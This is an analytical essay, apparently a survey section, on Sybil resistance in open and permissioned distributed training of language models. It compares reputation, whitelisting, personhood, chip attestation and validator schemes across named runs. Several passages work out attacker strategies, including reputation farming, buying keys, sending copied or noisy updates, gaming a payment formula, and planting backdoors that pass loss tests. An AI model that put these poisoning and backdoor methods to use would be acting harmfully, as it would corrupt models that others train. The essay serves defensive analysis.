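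If ten attack edges join 1,000 honest participants to 10,000 Sybils, the graph has a narrow bottleneck. An honest participant can start from its own node and trust the side it is on. Without that starting point, the bottleneck doesn't show which side is honest, because the two sides could have the same structure.

*SybilLimit*, by Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, uses random walks to find the honest side of a network. A walk starts at one participant and repeatedly moves to a randomly chosen contact. Suppose a million honest participants have ten links each, and 1,000 of those ten million link ends lead to Sybils. A typical 20-step walk then has about a 0.2% chance of crossing to the attacker's side. Roughly speaking, a participant accepts a stranger if their walks meet, and limits how many strangers it accepts through any one meeting point.

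With $n$ honest participants and $g$ attack edges, SybilLimit accepts at most on the order of

$$g \log n$$

SybilGuard, a protocol that preceded SybilLimit, could accept on the order of $\sqrt{n}\log n$ Sybils per attack edge in a network of $n$ honest users. With a million honest users, SybilLimit could accept about 10 to 30 per attack edge, so an attacker with 1,000 attack edges would get at most about 30,000 Sybils accepted, or 3% of the number of honest users.

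The bound assumes that attack edges are few compared with $n/\log n$ and that the honest part of the graph is fast-mixing, meaning that a short random walk from anywhere in it is about equally likely to end on any of its links. Slower mixing raises the number of accepted Sybils in proportion. No defence of this kind can do much better than this bound, because an attacker can always add a few Sybils per attack edge without making the graph look unusual.

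Real networks may not meet these assumptions. On some social networks, attackers have made many connections with honest users, who accept requests from strangers. Honest people also form close groups with few outside links, and these groups look much like clusters of Sybils. If twenty volunteers from one university join a run and know only one existing member, little in the graph distinguishes them from twenty fake accounts with one attack edge. Most people who offer a graphics card to a public run know nobody there.

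### A network defence for model training

Werthenbach and Pouwelse's defence, SybilWall, adapts the use of a network to training. They study decentralized learning without a server, in which each participant trains its own model, sends it to its neighbours in the network, and averages it with the models it receives.

FoolsGold could detect Sybils there only if two of them were neighbours of the same participant. An attacker can avoid detection by connecting only one Sybil to each victim. SybilWall therefore makes participants pass on signed records of the models others have sent. A participant picks one stored record at random to send to each neighbour, favouring those from nearby. With the setting used in the experiments, each extra step a record has travelled makes it 55% less likely to be chosen. A participant can then notice that a neighbour's record closely matches the record of a participant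 several steps away, and reduce the neighbour's weight.

SybilLimit assumes that attack edges are hard to get, but SybilWall assumes an attacker can create any number of Sybils and link them to any honest participants, so it doesn't limit how many get in. The defence relies on Sybils sending similar models and on every participant having at least one honest neighbour. It also assumes a maximum number of neighbours per identity, eight in the experiments, but an attacker with free keys can get around that by adding another identity.

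Werthenbach and Pouwelse tested SybilWall with 99 honest participants on four sets of images. On pictures of clothing, with an average of one attack edge per honest participant, SybilWall and several of the robust rules stopped an attack that swapped two labels. With an average of four, most of the alternatives failed, but SybilWall and FoolsGold were unaffected. SybilWall wasn't the best method in every test, but it was the only one that was always among the best. On handwritten digits, adding Sybils made the attacks less successful, because there were more matching records to find.

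Backdoors were harder to stop. Their success rate kept rising slowly as training went on, so Werthenbach and Pouwelse suggest ending the run once accuracy levels off. Adding a median step reduced the backdoors' success but lowered accuracy. Werthenbach and Pouwelse also acknowledge that SybilWall, like FoolsGold, is vulnerable to lone attackers and to Sybils that disguise their similarity.

They also assume that the attacker lacks the compute to train a different model for each Sybil, which may not hold if the attacker can rent processors. The experiments did not test whitewashing, because nobody joined or left while they ran.

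### Starting at 0.5

*OpenCLAW-Nexus* uses reputation without a trust graph. For each worker, it keeps a count $a$ of good results and a count $b$ of bad ones, both starting at 1. After each scored round, it multiplies both counts by 0.95, so that old results gradually lose importance, and adds 1 to the count for the latest result. The worker's reputation is

$$r = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

A newcomer therefore starts at 0.5. In the paper's tests, honest workers rose above 0.85 after about 50 rounds, while workers that often sent wrong gradients fell below 0.40.

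The system averages updates, weighting each by the worker's reputation multiplied by the amount of data the worker has. If everyone has the same amount, 100 proven workers with a reputation of 0.85 have a total weight of 85. An attacker whose new identities start at 0.5 needs 170 of them to match that weight, compared with 100 under equal weighting. The table shows how many identities the attacker needs at other starting scores, and what they cost at one cent each.

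| Starting score | Newcomers needed to match 100 workers at 0.85 | Cost at $0.01 each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 170 | $1.70 |
| 0.1 | 850 | $8.50 |
| 0.01 | 8,500 | $85 |

If newcomers start with any positive score, an attacker can succeed by creating enough identities. It may need fewer than the table shows if it can overstate its data. If each newcomer claims twice as much data as a proven worker has, 85 newcomers are enough. As with any weighted average, a single oversized update can also ruin the result unless the vote on the new model catches it.

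A starting score of zero removes this problem, but then nobody has any influence when the run begins. Stokkink and colleagues argue that reputation without a central authority has to start from nothing and grow with work. They accept that real systems must relax such rules, for instance by crediting some well-known identities with work at the start. Those identities then decide whose work counts.

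Whitewashing also makes the lower half of the scale useless against attackers. The unreliable workers in the tests kept their identities and fell below 0.40. An attacker who can create keys for free would replace any identity that fell below 0.5.

### What the delay for newcomers changes

To counter whitewashing, *OpenCLAW-Nexus* bars new identities for their first 100 cycles from coordinating the averaging and from taking part in votes that need a high level of agreement. Their updates can still enter the average, so 170 newcomers can match 100 proven workers there if the system selects them for training.

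Selection gives proven workers only a small advantage. Reputation makes up 30% of the selection score, so a newcomer is 0.105 points behind a worker whose reputation is 0.85. Hardware makes up 40%, and a newcomer with a somewhat better processor can close the gap. The system checks hardware claims with short tests, but unless it tests all identities at the same time, one machine can answer for many of them.

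For votes, the delay only postpones the attack. An attacker can register 10,000 keys on one day, and all of them will finish waiting together. Waiting uses no resources per key, whereas BTARD's probation requires separate computation for each.

A second rule bars identities from sensitive operations until there is enough evidence about them, whatever their score. By the paper's formula, that takes twelve scored rounds. This is a better barrier because the identities have to submit useful work. But the evaluators check only whether an update improves accuracy on a public set of images. An attacker could train one good update and send slightly altered copies under many names, and each copy might pass. An identity whose first five updates all pass already has a reputation of 0.87. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* looks for suspiciously similar voting but describes no such check for updates.

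The paper's Sybil experiment measured how often the network made the right decision about a new model, as judged by the public images. With 1,000 honest nodes and 300 Sybils, reputation-weighted voting was right in 84.2% of cases, compared with 62.8% for voting gated by a computational puzzle and 47.6% for stake-weighted voting.

This attack used far fewer Sybils than it would take to block or control decisions, but the network still got about one decision in six wrong. If the 1,000 honest nodes have a reputation of 0.85, their total weight is 850, while 300 Sybils at 0.5 have 150, or 15% of the total. Once Sybils can vote, about 850 of them would hold a third of the weight, enough to block nearly every decision, and about 3,400 could approve models on their own.

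The comparison with other defences is also weak evidence of how well they would work in general. The puzzle took five seconds of processor time, so one core could admit all 300 Sybils in 25 minutes. In a real stake system, Sybils without tokens would have no votes, so the stake-weighted result depends on how much stake the researchers gave them. Most of the paper's results come from single runs.

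### The patient attacker

A more serious attacker behaves well until its identities have high scores, then attacks. eCampusOntario's *Attacks and Defences* describes how someone can build an excellent reputation through many small transactions. In a training run, these transactions are ordinary updates, which the attacker has to compute anyway to look honest. The attack can come near the end, when there is little time to repair the model.

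*OpenCLAW-Nexus* calls this "reputation farming" and admits that it would delay detection. Its formula shows by how much. If an identity has a long, perfect record and then fails $k$ rounds in a row, its reputation is

$$r = 0.95^k$$

The score takes 14 failures to fall below a newcomer's 0.5. Until then, the attacker has more weight under its old name than it would under a new one.

An attacker can also mix good and bad work indefinitely. In the long run, an identity's average reputation equals the share of its rounds that the evaluators approve. An identity that attacks every tenth round and does good work in the others averages about 0.9, as high as many honest workers. If the attack is a backdoor that doesn't reduce accuracy on the public images, the evaluators approve those rounds too.

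Forgetting old results sooner would make a traitor's score fall faster. With a factor of 0.8 instead of 0.95, a perfect record drops below 0.5 after four failures. But honest workers would also lose their standing after a few wrong verdicts, and *OpenCLAW-Nexus* assumes that an evaluator is wrong 15% of the time. An attacker would also need fewer good rounds to replace an identity that has a bad record with a new one.

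*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* describes a protocol that limits the damage each malicious user can do, even if that user changes behaviour over time. But an attacker with 1,000 identities counts as 1,000 users, so its total damage can be much greater unless something else restricts the number of identities.

### Buying a good record

An attacker can buy a record instead of building one. A worker leaving a run no longer needs its key and can sell it, along with its reputation. The buyer skips the waiting period and gets the full weight at once. The same would apply to any run that keeps persistent ratings, as Gauntlet does. The network can't observe the sale, because the new owner signs messages with the same key.

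Friedman and Resnick cite two economic models of trade in names. In one, skilled people sell their names to less skilled ones, so a good name is weaker evidence of its current owner's skill. In the other, the chance to sell gives people a reason to protect their reputation until they leave. Being able to sell a name could also encourage honest work in a training run, but it lets attackers buy good reputations.

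Making a good reputation harder to earn demands more of Sybils, but also of honest newcomers. In *OpenCLAW-Nexus*, full nodes drop messages from low-reputation senders first. A newcomer starts with a score of 0.5 and can replace someone in a full contact list only by outscoring them by at least 0.15, so it can't replace anyone above 0.35. A volunteer who leaves for more than 100 cycles loses their score and starts again at 0.5, the same score as a new Sybil.

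## What does a permissioned set buy, and what does it cost?

Compute, stake and reputation limit Sybils without anyone having to decide who may take part. In a permissioned run, an approver, usually the organisation behind the project, makes that decision by keeping a whitelist of public keys, and the software ignores messages signed with any other key.

The approver is the kind of central authority that Douceur allowed as an exception, and it restores the fixed $n$ that the proofs for robust rules assume. With 30 approved workers, the median can tolerate 14 bad ones, and no outsider can change either number. But approval doesn't guarantee that at most 14 of the 30 are bad. That requires an honest approver, no single party holding many of the approvals, and a majority of members who stay honest and keep control of their machines.

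### How an approved majority can fail

An approver seeking control of the run can add 30 keys of its own to the 30 held by honest participants. Publishing the list helps only a little, because a key doesn't reveal who holds it. A project can divide the decision among several approvers, for example by requiring signatures from three of five. Admitting Sybils then takes three dishonest approvers, as does keeping a newcomer out. Requiring four signatures raises the number needed to admit Sybils to four, but lowers the number needed to block an honest applicant to two.

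Honest approvers make mistakes. Suppose a convincing false application costs $a$ to prepare and succeeds with probability $q$. An approval then costs the attacker $a/q$ on average, and matching $h$ honest members costs

$$M = \frac{h\,a}{q}$$

If false company papers cost $200 and one application in ten succeeds, an attacker needs about 300 applications, costing about $60,000, to match 30 members. That many applications for such a small run should worry the approver. If applications are free to prepare, careful screening only delays the attacker.

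Members can also change after approval. If each of 30 members independently has a 10% chance of being compromised, the chance that 15 or more are compromised is about one in 28 million. But members of a training run usually install the same software, and one flaw in it could give an attacker all 30 machines at once. The one-in-28-million figure therefore applies only to faults that occur independently.

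### Approving workers or approving validators

A project can whitelist its workers, its validators or both. Approving the workers supplies the $n$ and $B$ that an aggregation rule needs, but the project still needs that rule or some other check on the updates, because an approved worker can be faulty. Even if the workers are approved, an attacker can outvote the honest validators and reject every update when anyone can register as a validator.

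If only the validators need approval, anyone can still contribute training updates. The validators can test these updates on trusted data, as in Zeno, though a hidden backdoor may still pass.

A list of validators can be much shorter than a list of workers, which makes approval easier but each approval more valuable to an attacker. With seven validators and a median score, any four acting together can control the score. If each validator has an independent 10% chance of being compromised, the probability that four or more are compromised is about 0.3%. That is more than 70,000 times the figure for 30 workers.

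What the list limits also depends on what the approver certifies. It might be a legal organisation, a unique person or a physical chip.

### Certifying an organisation

To certify a company or university, the approver checks its registration, confirms that the applicant is authorized to act for it, and records its public key. In every round, the server checks the signature on each update against the recorded key. The hospital study described earlier used this kind of certification, and nothing the uncertified Sybils sent affected its model.

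The approver can revoke an organisation's access simply by deleting its key. The organisation can't easily return under a new name if the approver remembers who owns it. But deleting the key doesn't remove the organisation's past updates from the model, so the project also needs old copies of the model to go back to.

The certificate limits the number of registered organisations, but one owner may have several companies, and founding another is cheap in many countries. The approver therefore has to find out who controls each applicant, which takes more work than looking up a registration number. It also has to decide whether two departments of one university count as one member or two.

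### Certifying a person

Proof of personhood aims to give each human exactly one credential, which carries one vote or one share of the rewards. The issuer must establish that the applicant is a real person and has no credential yet. Government documents can establish both, but they reveal every applicant's identity to the issuer.

Other systems don't require identity documents. At a pseudonym party, people gather at fixed times and each leaves with one anonymous token, since nobody can be in two places at once. Idena, a blockchain network, has everyone solve picture puzzles in the same two-minute window, which makes it hard for one person to validate two accounts. Douceur likewise required resource tests to be simultaneous. Idena's check works only as long as software can't solve the puzzles. World ID uses a device called the Orb to scan an applicant's iris and compares the resulting code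 with those already registered.

Biometric comparison gets harder as the register grows. If two different people match by mistake with probability $f$, a new applicant falsely matches someone among $N$ registered people with probability

$$1-(1-f)^N$$

If $f$ is one in a billion, about 1% of honest applicants would be wrongly rejected from a register of ten million people, and 63% from a register of a billion. Requiring a closer match would reduce these errors but make it easier for the same person to register twice.

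When a person joins a run, a zero-knowledge proof can show that they hold a valid credential without revealing which one. The credential can also produce a different pseudonym for each run but only one per run, like the once-only names that Friedman and Resnick proposed, so someone banned from a run can't rejoin it under another. Lost credentials are harder to handle, because an issuer that replaces one without cancelling the old one has given that person two, and the issuer must be able to find the old one to cancel it.

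A personhood credential limits an attacker to one identity per person recruited, but the attacker may be able to recruit many more people than want to attack. If 30 people will lend their credentials for $50 each, an attacker can match 30 honest participants for $1,500. The credential also gives no information about hardware. A person with a laptop and a person with a data centre each get one, so it suits votes better than updates.

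### Certifying a chip

In hardware attestation, the manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and signs the matching public key. Nvidia introduced this for graphics processors with the H100, a data-centre model. A checker sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with a description of its firmware and settings. The checker then verifies the manufacturer's signature and looks up whether the manufacturer has revoked the chip's certificate.

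A valid answer proves that a genuine chip took part in the exchange, but the same chip could answer for fifty accounts, so the project must record each chip's public key and accept it for only one account at a time. The project must also tie the answer to the machine that does the training, or an attacker could forward the question to a genuine chip elsewhere.

Rented chips complicate revocation. If the project bans a chip after an attack, the attacker can return it to the cloud provider and rent another, and the next customer gets the banned one. A manufacturer can revoke a chip whose secret key has leaked, but until it learns of the leak, anyone with the key can imitate the chip. Participants have physical access to their chips, as well as the time and tools to attack them.

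The number of certified chips measures compute, so this method gives the same bound as proof of compute, without puzzles or repeated gradient computations. It also has the same weakness, since one owner may have hundreds of chips. An attacker with 112 H100s would have matched the largest number that INTELLECT-1, described below, used at once.

Attestation can also cover the software on the machine. If the processor and graphics chip together attest that the training program is unmodified, and that program fetches its assigned data itself, the checker has evidence about the update as well as the hardware. This is stronger evidence than a count of chips, but everyone has to trust the manufacturer, and volunteers with gaming cards generally can't take part because their cards lack the feature.

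### INTELLECT-1

INTELLECT-1 is a language model with 10 billion parameters that the company Prime Intellect trained with outside contributors in late 2024. Lidin and colleagues class it as a permissioned run in their report on Covenant-72B, but Prime Intellect's own account is less clear. The company launched the run with a post, *INTELLECT–1*, that invited "anyone" to contribute computing power through its platform and promised an easier way to use one's own hardware later. The post named no criteria for joining, and *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) doesn't describe an approval procedure.

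All the machines had to join one virtual private network because the communication software needed private addresses. The administrator of such a network can refuse a machine, so the network can serve as a whitelist even if nobody set it up as one.

Jaghouar and colleagues report that 30 independent providers contributed during 42 days of training. The run began with four nodes and reached at most 14 at once, each with eight H100s. The acknowledgements thank several companies, including Hugging Face and Arcee AI, but most of the names are online handles. Prime Intellect may have known who was behind them. An outside reader can't check whether two handles belong to one person, or whether the contributors controlled the software on the machines they provided.

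The nodes were in at most eight data centres. Someone who broke into one might have gained control of every node there, so against that attacker the run had at most eight independent members, however many providers it had.

The defences dealt with machines that stopped working. Every node sent a signal every two seconds, and the software removed any node that sent none for six seconds. If a node failed while the nodes were combining their updates, the others tried again without it. When four of the twelve nodes dropped out at the same time, training became unstable and the team returned to a saved copy of the model.

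A node that kept signalling while sending wrong numbers would have passed all of this. The software took a plain average of the pseudo-gradients, and the report describes no test of their content. Before sending, each node cut off extreme values to compress its update, but it set the limits at six standard deviations from the mean of the numbers it was compressing, so an update enlarged a hundredfold would get limits a hundred times as wide. In the terms of the earlier proofs, $n$ was known and the run tolerated only $B = 0$.

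It would also have been hard to find the culprit afterwards. The nodes combined their updates in a ring, where each node adds its numbers to a running total and passes the result on, so no machine holds every node's separate update. Unless the nodes keep signed copies of their updates, the operators may not know which member to remove after the average is ruined, even if they have a complete list of members.

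INTELLECT-1's method of admitting new nodes also depended on few joining. All active nodes paused while a new one downloaded the model, which took 30 to 60 minutes. With 14 nodes, an hour's pause wastes 112 processor-hours. This hardly mattered because the team added nodes only every few days. In a run open to anyone, an attacker could stop training all day by joining 24 times, unless the project admitted new nodes in batches.

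### Psyche Consilience

Psyche is Nous Research's training network, coordinated by a program on the Solana blockchain. According to Nous Research's *ANNOUNCING NOUS PSYCHE ON SOLANA*, the company would begin with a whitelist and screen computing providers centrally, then move to a permissionless network "over time". The company asked anyone interested in joining to contact it. An earlier test of the same software, in 2024, used machines from Oracle, Lambda Labs and three other providers.

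The first run on Psyche was Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes the plan for it and how the network operates, but doesn't give the number of participants.

The whitelist matters a great deal because machines on Psyche identify each other by public keys they generate themselves. If a client (Psyche's name for a worker) receives nothing from another, it reports this to the coordinator, which removes the silent client after enough reports. Some clients also act as witnesses, and training continues only if enough of them respond. With free entry, Sybils could falsely report honest clients as silent, or halt the run by withholding their own witness statements.

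The witnesses mainly confirm that clients have shared their results. They use a Bloom filter, a compact record that can show a result is missing but occasionally marks a missing one as present. Nous Research was working on finding wrong results by giving two clients the same data and comparing what they send. The comparison has to allow a margin because honest results differ slightly, partly from rounding and partly from small differences between the clients' copies of the model.

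The company measures the difference between two results in three ways, since an attacker could exploit any measure used alone. For example, shuffling the values doesn't affect a measure of which entries the results have in common, but a position-by-position comparison would detect it. Nous Research had a theoretical model for verification but described a practical version as "still an open problem".

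A whitelist makes duplicated work a better check for false results. If the approver knows which organisation owns each machine, the coordinator can give the same data to two different organisations, and a false result survives only if both collude. In an open network, the same person might own both machines.

Psyche can also compress updates by sending only the sign of each selected number. Nous Research introduced this to save bandwidth. It also stops a client from gaining influence by enlarging its numbers, though the client can still reverse every sign.

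It isn't clear that the joining rules have changed. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* treats Consilience as a completed milestone and announces several new runs, coordinated by programs on Solana "with no human intermediary". A program can enforce a whitelist without human help, but someone still has to write the list, and the post doesn't announce an end to whitelisting. The cloud vendor Spheron lists a run's authorization requirements among the conditions for joining Psyche, which suggests that each run may set its own. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3*, about a later model, describes nodes spread across data centres and a network secured by Solana's consensus. That consensus protects the record of who took part and what the coordinator decided, but it doesn't check whether participants computed their updates correctly.

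### Someone to hold responsible

The main advantage of approving members may be legal and practical rather than mathematical. An approved company has a contract, a reputation under its legal name and assets that a court can seize, so it has more to lose than a deposit of tokens. The project can also call an approved member whose machine is sending bad results, which is often enough when the cause is a broken graphics card. If an unknown participant's machine had the same fault, the project could not tell it from an attack.

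Holding a member responsible requires evidence, though. A signed update shows which key sent it, and repeating the calculation can show that the update was wrong, but neither shows whether the member cheated, made a mistake or was hacked. INTELLECT-1's ring might not even have shown which key sent an update. Psyche does better on this point because clients download each other's results separately and can tell which key each came from.

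Personhood credentials and chip certificates give much less of this advantage, because a project can ban an anonymous person or a processor but can't sue either.

### The power to refuse

An approver that can keep out Sybils can also keep out competitors, critics or everyone from a particular country. It might do so unwillingly, because a government could order it to remove certain members or an attacker could threaten its staff. Since all admissions go through the approver, there is only one party to pressure. Rejected applicants may never learn why, especially if the project publishes no criteria.

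Letting one company approve participants conflicts with the reasons for decentralising. Nous Research presented Psyche as a way to keep advanced AI from being controlled by "a few corporations and oligarchs", but the same announcement gave the company control over who could join. The whitelist was meant to be temporary, but removing it depends on solving verification, so the company has a good reason to keep it until then.

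Applicants also give up some privacy to be approved. A hostile government can use a list of legal names to find people to question, and a hacker can use it to find machines to attack. An approver can keep the names secret and publish only the keys, but then outsiders can't check whether one party holds several keys. Anonymous personhood credentials reduce the privacy problem but don't remove it, because applicants still have to give somebody a document or an iris scan.

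### A smaller pool of compute

A whitelist can leave out people who would have contributed. Lidin and colleagues argue that earlier runs over the internet did not fully democratise participation because they relied on whitelisted contributors. The company Pluralis has trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model in a public run on more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards, and screening the owners of so many cards one by one would be a lot of work. INTELLECT-1 used at most 112 H100 processors at once, but the two counts aren't directly comparable because an H100 does much more work than a consumer card.

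The table compares the two whitelisted runs with Covenant-72B, which was open to strangers. Tokens here are pieces of text, not currency. Multiplying parameters by tokens gives a rough measure of training compute. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%. The Consilience figures are for the checkpoint that Lidin and colleagues tested.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute relative to INTELLECT-1 | MMLU score |
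|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 1 | 32.7% |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 4.8 | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 7.9 | 67.1% |

The open run was the largest and scored highest, so a large run can evidently succeed without a whitelist. But the table is poor evidence that whitelisting held the other two back. Both had whitelists, yet INTELLECT-1 scored higher than Consilience with about a fifth of the compute. The three runs also differed in their training text and methods. Nous Research had planned to train Consilience on 20 trillion tokens, which would have taken about ten times as much compute as Covenant-72B. The tested checkpoint had been trained on only 6% of that number of tokens, and Nous Research doesn't attribute the shortfall to a lack of approved providers in its posts.

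## What have open training runs relied on in practice?

Covenant-72B's organisers relied on a validator to choose which updates to use in each round, because without a whitelist they couldn't count on knowing who had sent them. Other open runs have relied on hardware requirements, repeated calculations or a company's own machines. In each of these runs, some party has more power than an ordinary worker, and a Sybil attacker's chances depend largely on how that party counts and judges accounts.

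### How Gauntlet judges a worker

Gauntlet, the scoring scheme used for Covenant-72B, combines checks that take little compute with a loss test like Zeno's and a rating that carries over from round to round. Lidin and colleagues first used it in 2025 to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters. Workers upload their pseudo-gradients to cloud storage that everyone on the network can read, and the validator downloads them from there.

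The checks that need little compute cover many workers in every round. A worker fails if its upload is missing, has the wrong format or arrives outside a short time window. Each worker also sends two values from every tensor (a block of parameters) in its copy of the model, and the validator compares them with its own copy. In the 2025 run, every round moved each parameter up or down by the same amount, so the average gap showed roughly how many rounds a worker's copy was out of sync. A gap of more than three rounds counted as a failure.

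The main test is Zeno's loss comparison without the penalty for size. For worker $p$ with pseudo-gradient $\Delta_p$, the validator computes

$$\text{LossScore}_p(D) = L(\theta, D) - L(\theta - \beta\Delta_p, D)$$

where $L(\theta, D)$ is the current model's loss on a small random batch $D$ of training data. The step $\beta$ is smaller than the one used in training, because a single worker's update is noisier than the average and a full step could make a good update look harmful.

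These scores vary so much between rounds that a worker's score in one round is a poor predictor of its score in the next. The validator also has time to test only a few workers per round, five in the 2025 run. It therefore keeps only the tested workers' ranking and feeds it into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. A worker that keeps beating the others it is tested with gradually gets a high rating.

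The loss test alone would reward a worker for uploading a copy of somebody else's good update. To prevent this, the validator assigns each worker its own portion of data for the round and tests the update on that portion as well as on random data. Suppose an honest update lowers the loss by 0.006 on the worker's assigned data and by 0.004 on random data. A copied update comes from training on someone else's portion, so it should do about equally well on both. The validator records only which of the two improvements is larger, and keeps a running average:

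$$\mu_p \leftarrow \gamma\mu_p + (1-\gamma)\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\text{LossScore}_p(D_p) - \text{LossScore}_p(D_{\text{rand}})\big)$$

Here $D_p$ is the assigned data and $\gamma$ sets how slowly the average changes. An honest worker's $\mu_p$ should become positive, while a copier's should stay near zero. Each failed low-compute check multiplies $\mu_p$ by 0.75, so three failures in a row reduce it to 42% of its former value.

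The worker's final score is $\mu_p$ times its rating. Since $\mu_p$ starts at zero, every new account starts with a score of zero. A thousand idle accounts therefore can't outrank one proven worker, unlike in a reputation system that starts newcomers at 0.5.

### What one owner can gain from several accounts

The data test makes it harder to use one calculation for two accounts, but may not rule it out. Suppose a worker with two accounts trains a single copy of the model on half of each account's assigned data and uploads the result twice. The update should still do slightly better on each account's data than on random data. Because the validator records only the sign of the difference, a slight advantage repeated often enough could give both accounts a positive $\mu_p$. Checking for identical files would not help if the worker added a little noise to one of them. Lidin and colleagues did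 not test this case.

The payment rule is meant to discourage owners from splitting their hardware across accounts. The validator subtracts the lowest score on the network from every worker's score, squares the results and pays workers in proportion to the squares. This favours an owner who puts ten processors behind one account, but only if combining them raises the score enough. If the lowest score is zero and ten separate accounts would each score $y$, a combined account earns more only when its score exceeds $\sqrt{10}\,y$, or about $3.2y$. OpenSkill ratings depend on the order of finish and not on the margin, so ten times the hardware need not produce three times the rating.

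Subtracting the lowest score also lets an attacker collect pay for idle accounts, at least under the published formula. Suppose five honest workers score 4 each and an attacker has ten idle accounts at 0, which earn nothing. The attacker then adds an account that deliberately does worse on its assigned data than on random data, scoring −4. Subtracting −4 raises each honest worker's score to 8 and each idle account's to 4, which square to 64 and 16. The ten idle accounts together now receive a third of the pay (160 of 480). A rule that pays nothing for scores of zero or less would prevent this, and the software in use may have had such a rule.

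This trick earns money but gives no influence over the model, because the validator averages only the top scorers' updates. It weights those updates equally, which gives an attacker who wants influence a reason to split into several accounts. Two accounts in the top group have twice the influence of one, however strong that one is.

### Selection in Covenant-72B

Lidin and colleagues used a modified version of the same scheme for Covenant-72B. A worker gets a negative score if its update improves the model more on random data than on its assigned data. The validator selects at most 20 workers per round, and the software scales their updates relative to their median size so that one huge update can't dominate. The workers then take a plain average of the scaled updates.

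Over the whole run, an average of 24.4 workers submitted updates each round, and 16.9 had theirs included. The limit of 20 probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since 24.4 workers would usually have been enough to fill it. Lidin and colleagues attribute the exclusions partly to failed checks, low quality and suspected copying. The 7.5 workers left out per round can't be taken as a count of attackers, because some may have had slow connections or been honest reserves, whom the project wanted so that it could quickly replace anyone who left.

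Once the validator has chosen the updates, averaging them offers little further protection. Scaling limits the size of each update but not its direction. Suppose the average includes 17 updates of length one. A tenth of each honest update's squared length is a signal that the honest workers share, and the rest is independent noise. Each honest update then contributes about 0.32 in the shared direction. If 13 are honest, they contribute 4.1 in total, and four attackers pushing in the opposite direction nearly cancel them. With five attackers and twelve honest workers, the model moves backwards. A coordinate-wise median might do better or worse here, depending on how the noise is spread, but the average fails well before attackers submit half of the updates.

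Updates that point straight backwards would do very badly in the loss test, so the validator should remove attackers who send them, but it may not test those attackers in time. If it tests five of 24 workers per round, as many as in the 2025 run, a given worker has a 79% chance of going untested. If five attackers earned good ratings and then all attacked in the same round, there would be a 27% chance that none of them was tested. The checks that need little compute cover the top group in every round, but they would pass a harmful update of the right format. Lidin and colleagues list among the scheme's weaknesses that a worker can do damage once before its score falls.

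Gauntlet's loss tests can also miss a backdoor, as Zeno's can. An attacker could train properly on its assigned data, add some examples with a hidden trigger and pass both loss tests every time. Repeating the work can't catch this, because Gauntlet lets workers choose extra data and settings so that they can look for better ones.

To fill 11 of the top 20 places at the expected minimum of eight B200s per worker, an attacker needs 88 processors, which would cost $440 an hour at the middle rate assumed earlier. That is less than the $680 for matching 17 honest workers, because the 20-place limit excludes some honest workers. But the attacker has to outrank the workers it replaces, so it may need more than the minimum hardware for each account. In a simulation for the 2025 paper, a worker that processed twice as much data as another got a clearly higher rating.

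### The validator behind the list

Neither paper's account of Gauntlet identifies who ran the validator that made these selections. In the 2025 version, the validator with the most stake makes them, and the Covenant-72B paper mentions only "a validator". The project's own developers are an obvious guess, but stake can come from many supporters, and a guess is a weak reason to trust the one party that chose every contributor.

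A dishonest validator could list only its accomplices' accounts. Workers can run modified software that ignores the list, but their copies of the model would then drift from the validator's and fail the check on matching parameters. Newcomers also load the model from a location the top validator supplies. Bittensor's consensus rule limits how much validators with a minority of the stake can affect workers' pay, but it doesn't correct the list of accounts. Lidin and colleagues chose this arrangement for simplicity and say later versions could decentralise it.

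Outsiders could detect crude favouritism by the validator because the uploads are readable. Anyone with enough hardware can load the model and check whether the selected updates reduce the loss more than the rejected ones. But the papers describe no way for an outsider who found a false selection to overrule the validator.

The run also depended on Cloudflare, whose storage service held the uploads. Cloudflare's timestamps showed whether an upload arrived on time, so a fault at the company or a malicious employee could have made honest workers look late.

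### Seventy accounts, and how many owners?

At least 70 accounts contributed to Covenant-72B. Lidin and colleagues counted them from the blockchain by UID, the number that identifies a slot on a Bittensor subnet. Because a slot keeps its number when it passes to a new owner, they call the count "a lower bound on the true number of distinct participants".

That would follow only if no owner had more than one UID. If ten owners held seven UIDs each, only ten parties took part. If each of the 70 UIDs changed owners once, up to 140 parties could have taken part. The number of independent parties could therefore be lower or higher than the number of UIDs.

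The hardware requirement doesn't show how many separate owners took part. The average of 24.4 active workers implies about 195 B200s at any one time, which could belong to two dozen small companies or to one customer of a large cloud provider. Blockchain records might reveal some common owners, for example if one wallet paid for several registrations. But an owner could use separate wallets to look like several people, so finding no link would be weak evidence that the workers had different owners.

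This uncertainty might not matter much for a blockchain payment system, which needs the holders of most of the stake to be honest, however many of them there are. It matters more for Covenant-72B because the main claim made for the run is about participation, and the run's success doesn't show how widely control over the updates was spread.

### Pluralis's public runs

Pluralis instead ran the critical machines itself. Its first large public run, Node-0, in September 2025, used the more than 1,700 graphics cards mentioned earlier. Pluralis counts only 303 active participants, an average of more than five cards each, so counting cards instead of participants makes the crowd look much larger.

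In Pluralis's Node-0 run, a server called the authorizer admitted machines after checking that they ran the official software. Pluralis describes this as "a weak form of verification" and leaves Byzantine-robust training for later. Someone who controls a machine may be able to fake the response that unmodified software would give, unless the hardware provides proof of which program is running.

The next run, Pluralis-8B, lasted from 14 May to 23 June 2026. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Agora* that 330 contributor machines helped train the 8.6-billion-parameter model. Anyone could apply, but a machine needed 80 gigabytes of RAM, an accepted type of graphics card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, a download speed of 200 megabits per second and low latency to the other machines. The authorizer checked these conditions automatically and gave each accepted machine a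 signed credential. Credentials expired quickly, so Pluralis could expel a machine by refusing to renew its credential.

By the definition used here, the run was permissionless as long as the authorizer only applied published conditions. But Pluralis could change the conditions during the run and bar any account it chose. Avraham and colleagues say that the run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes".

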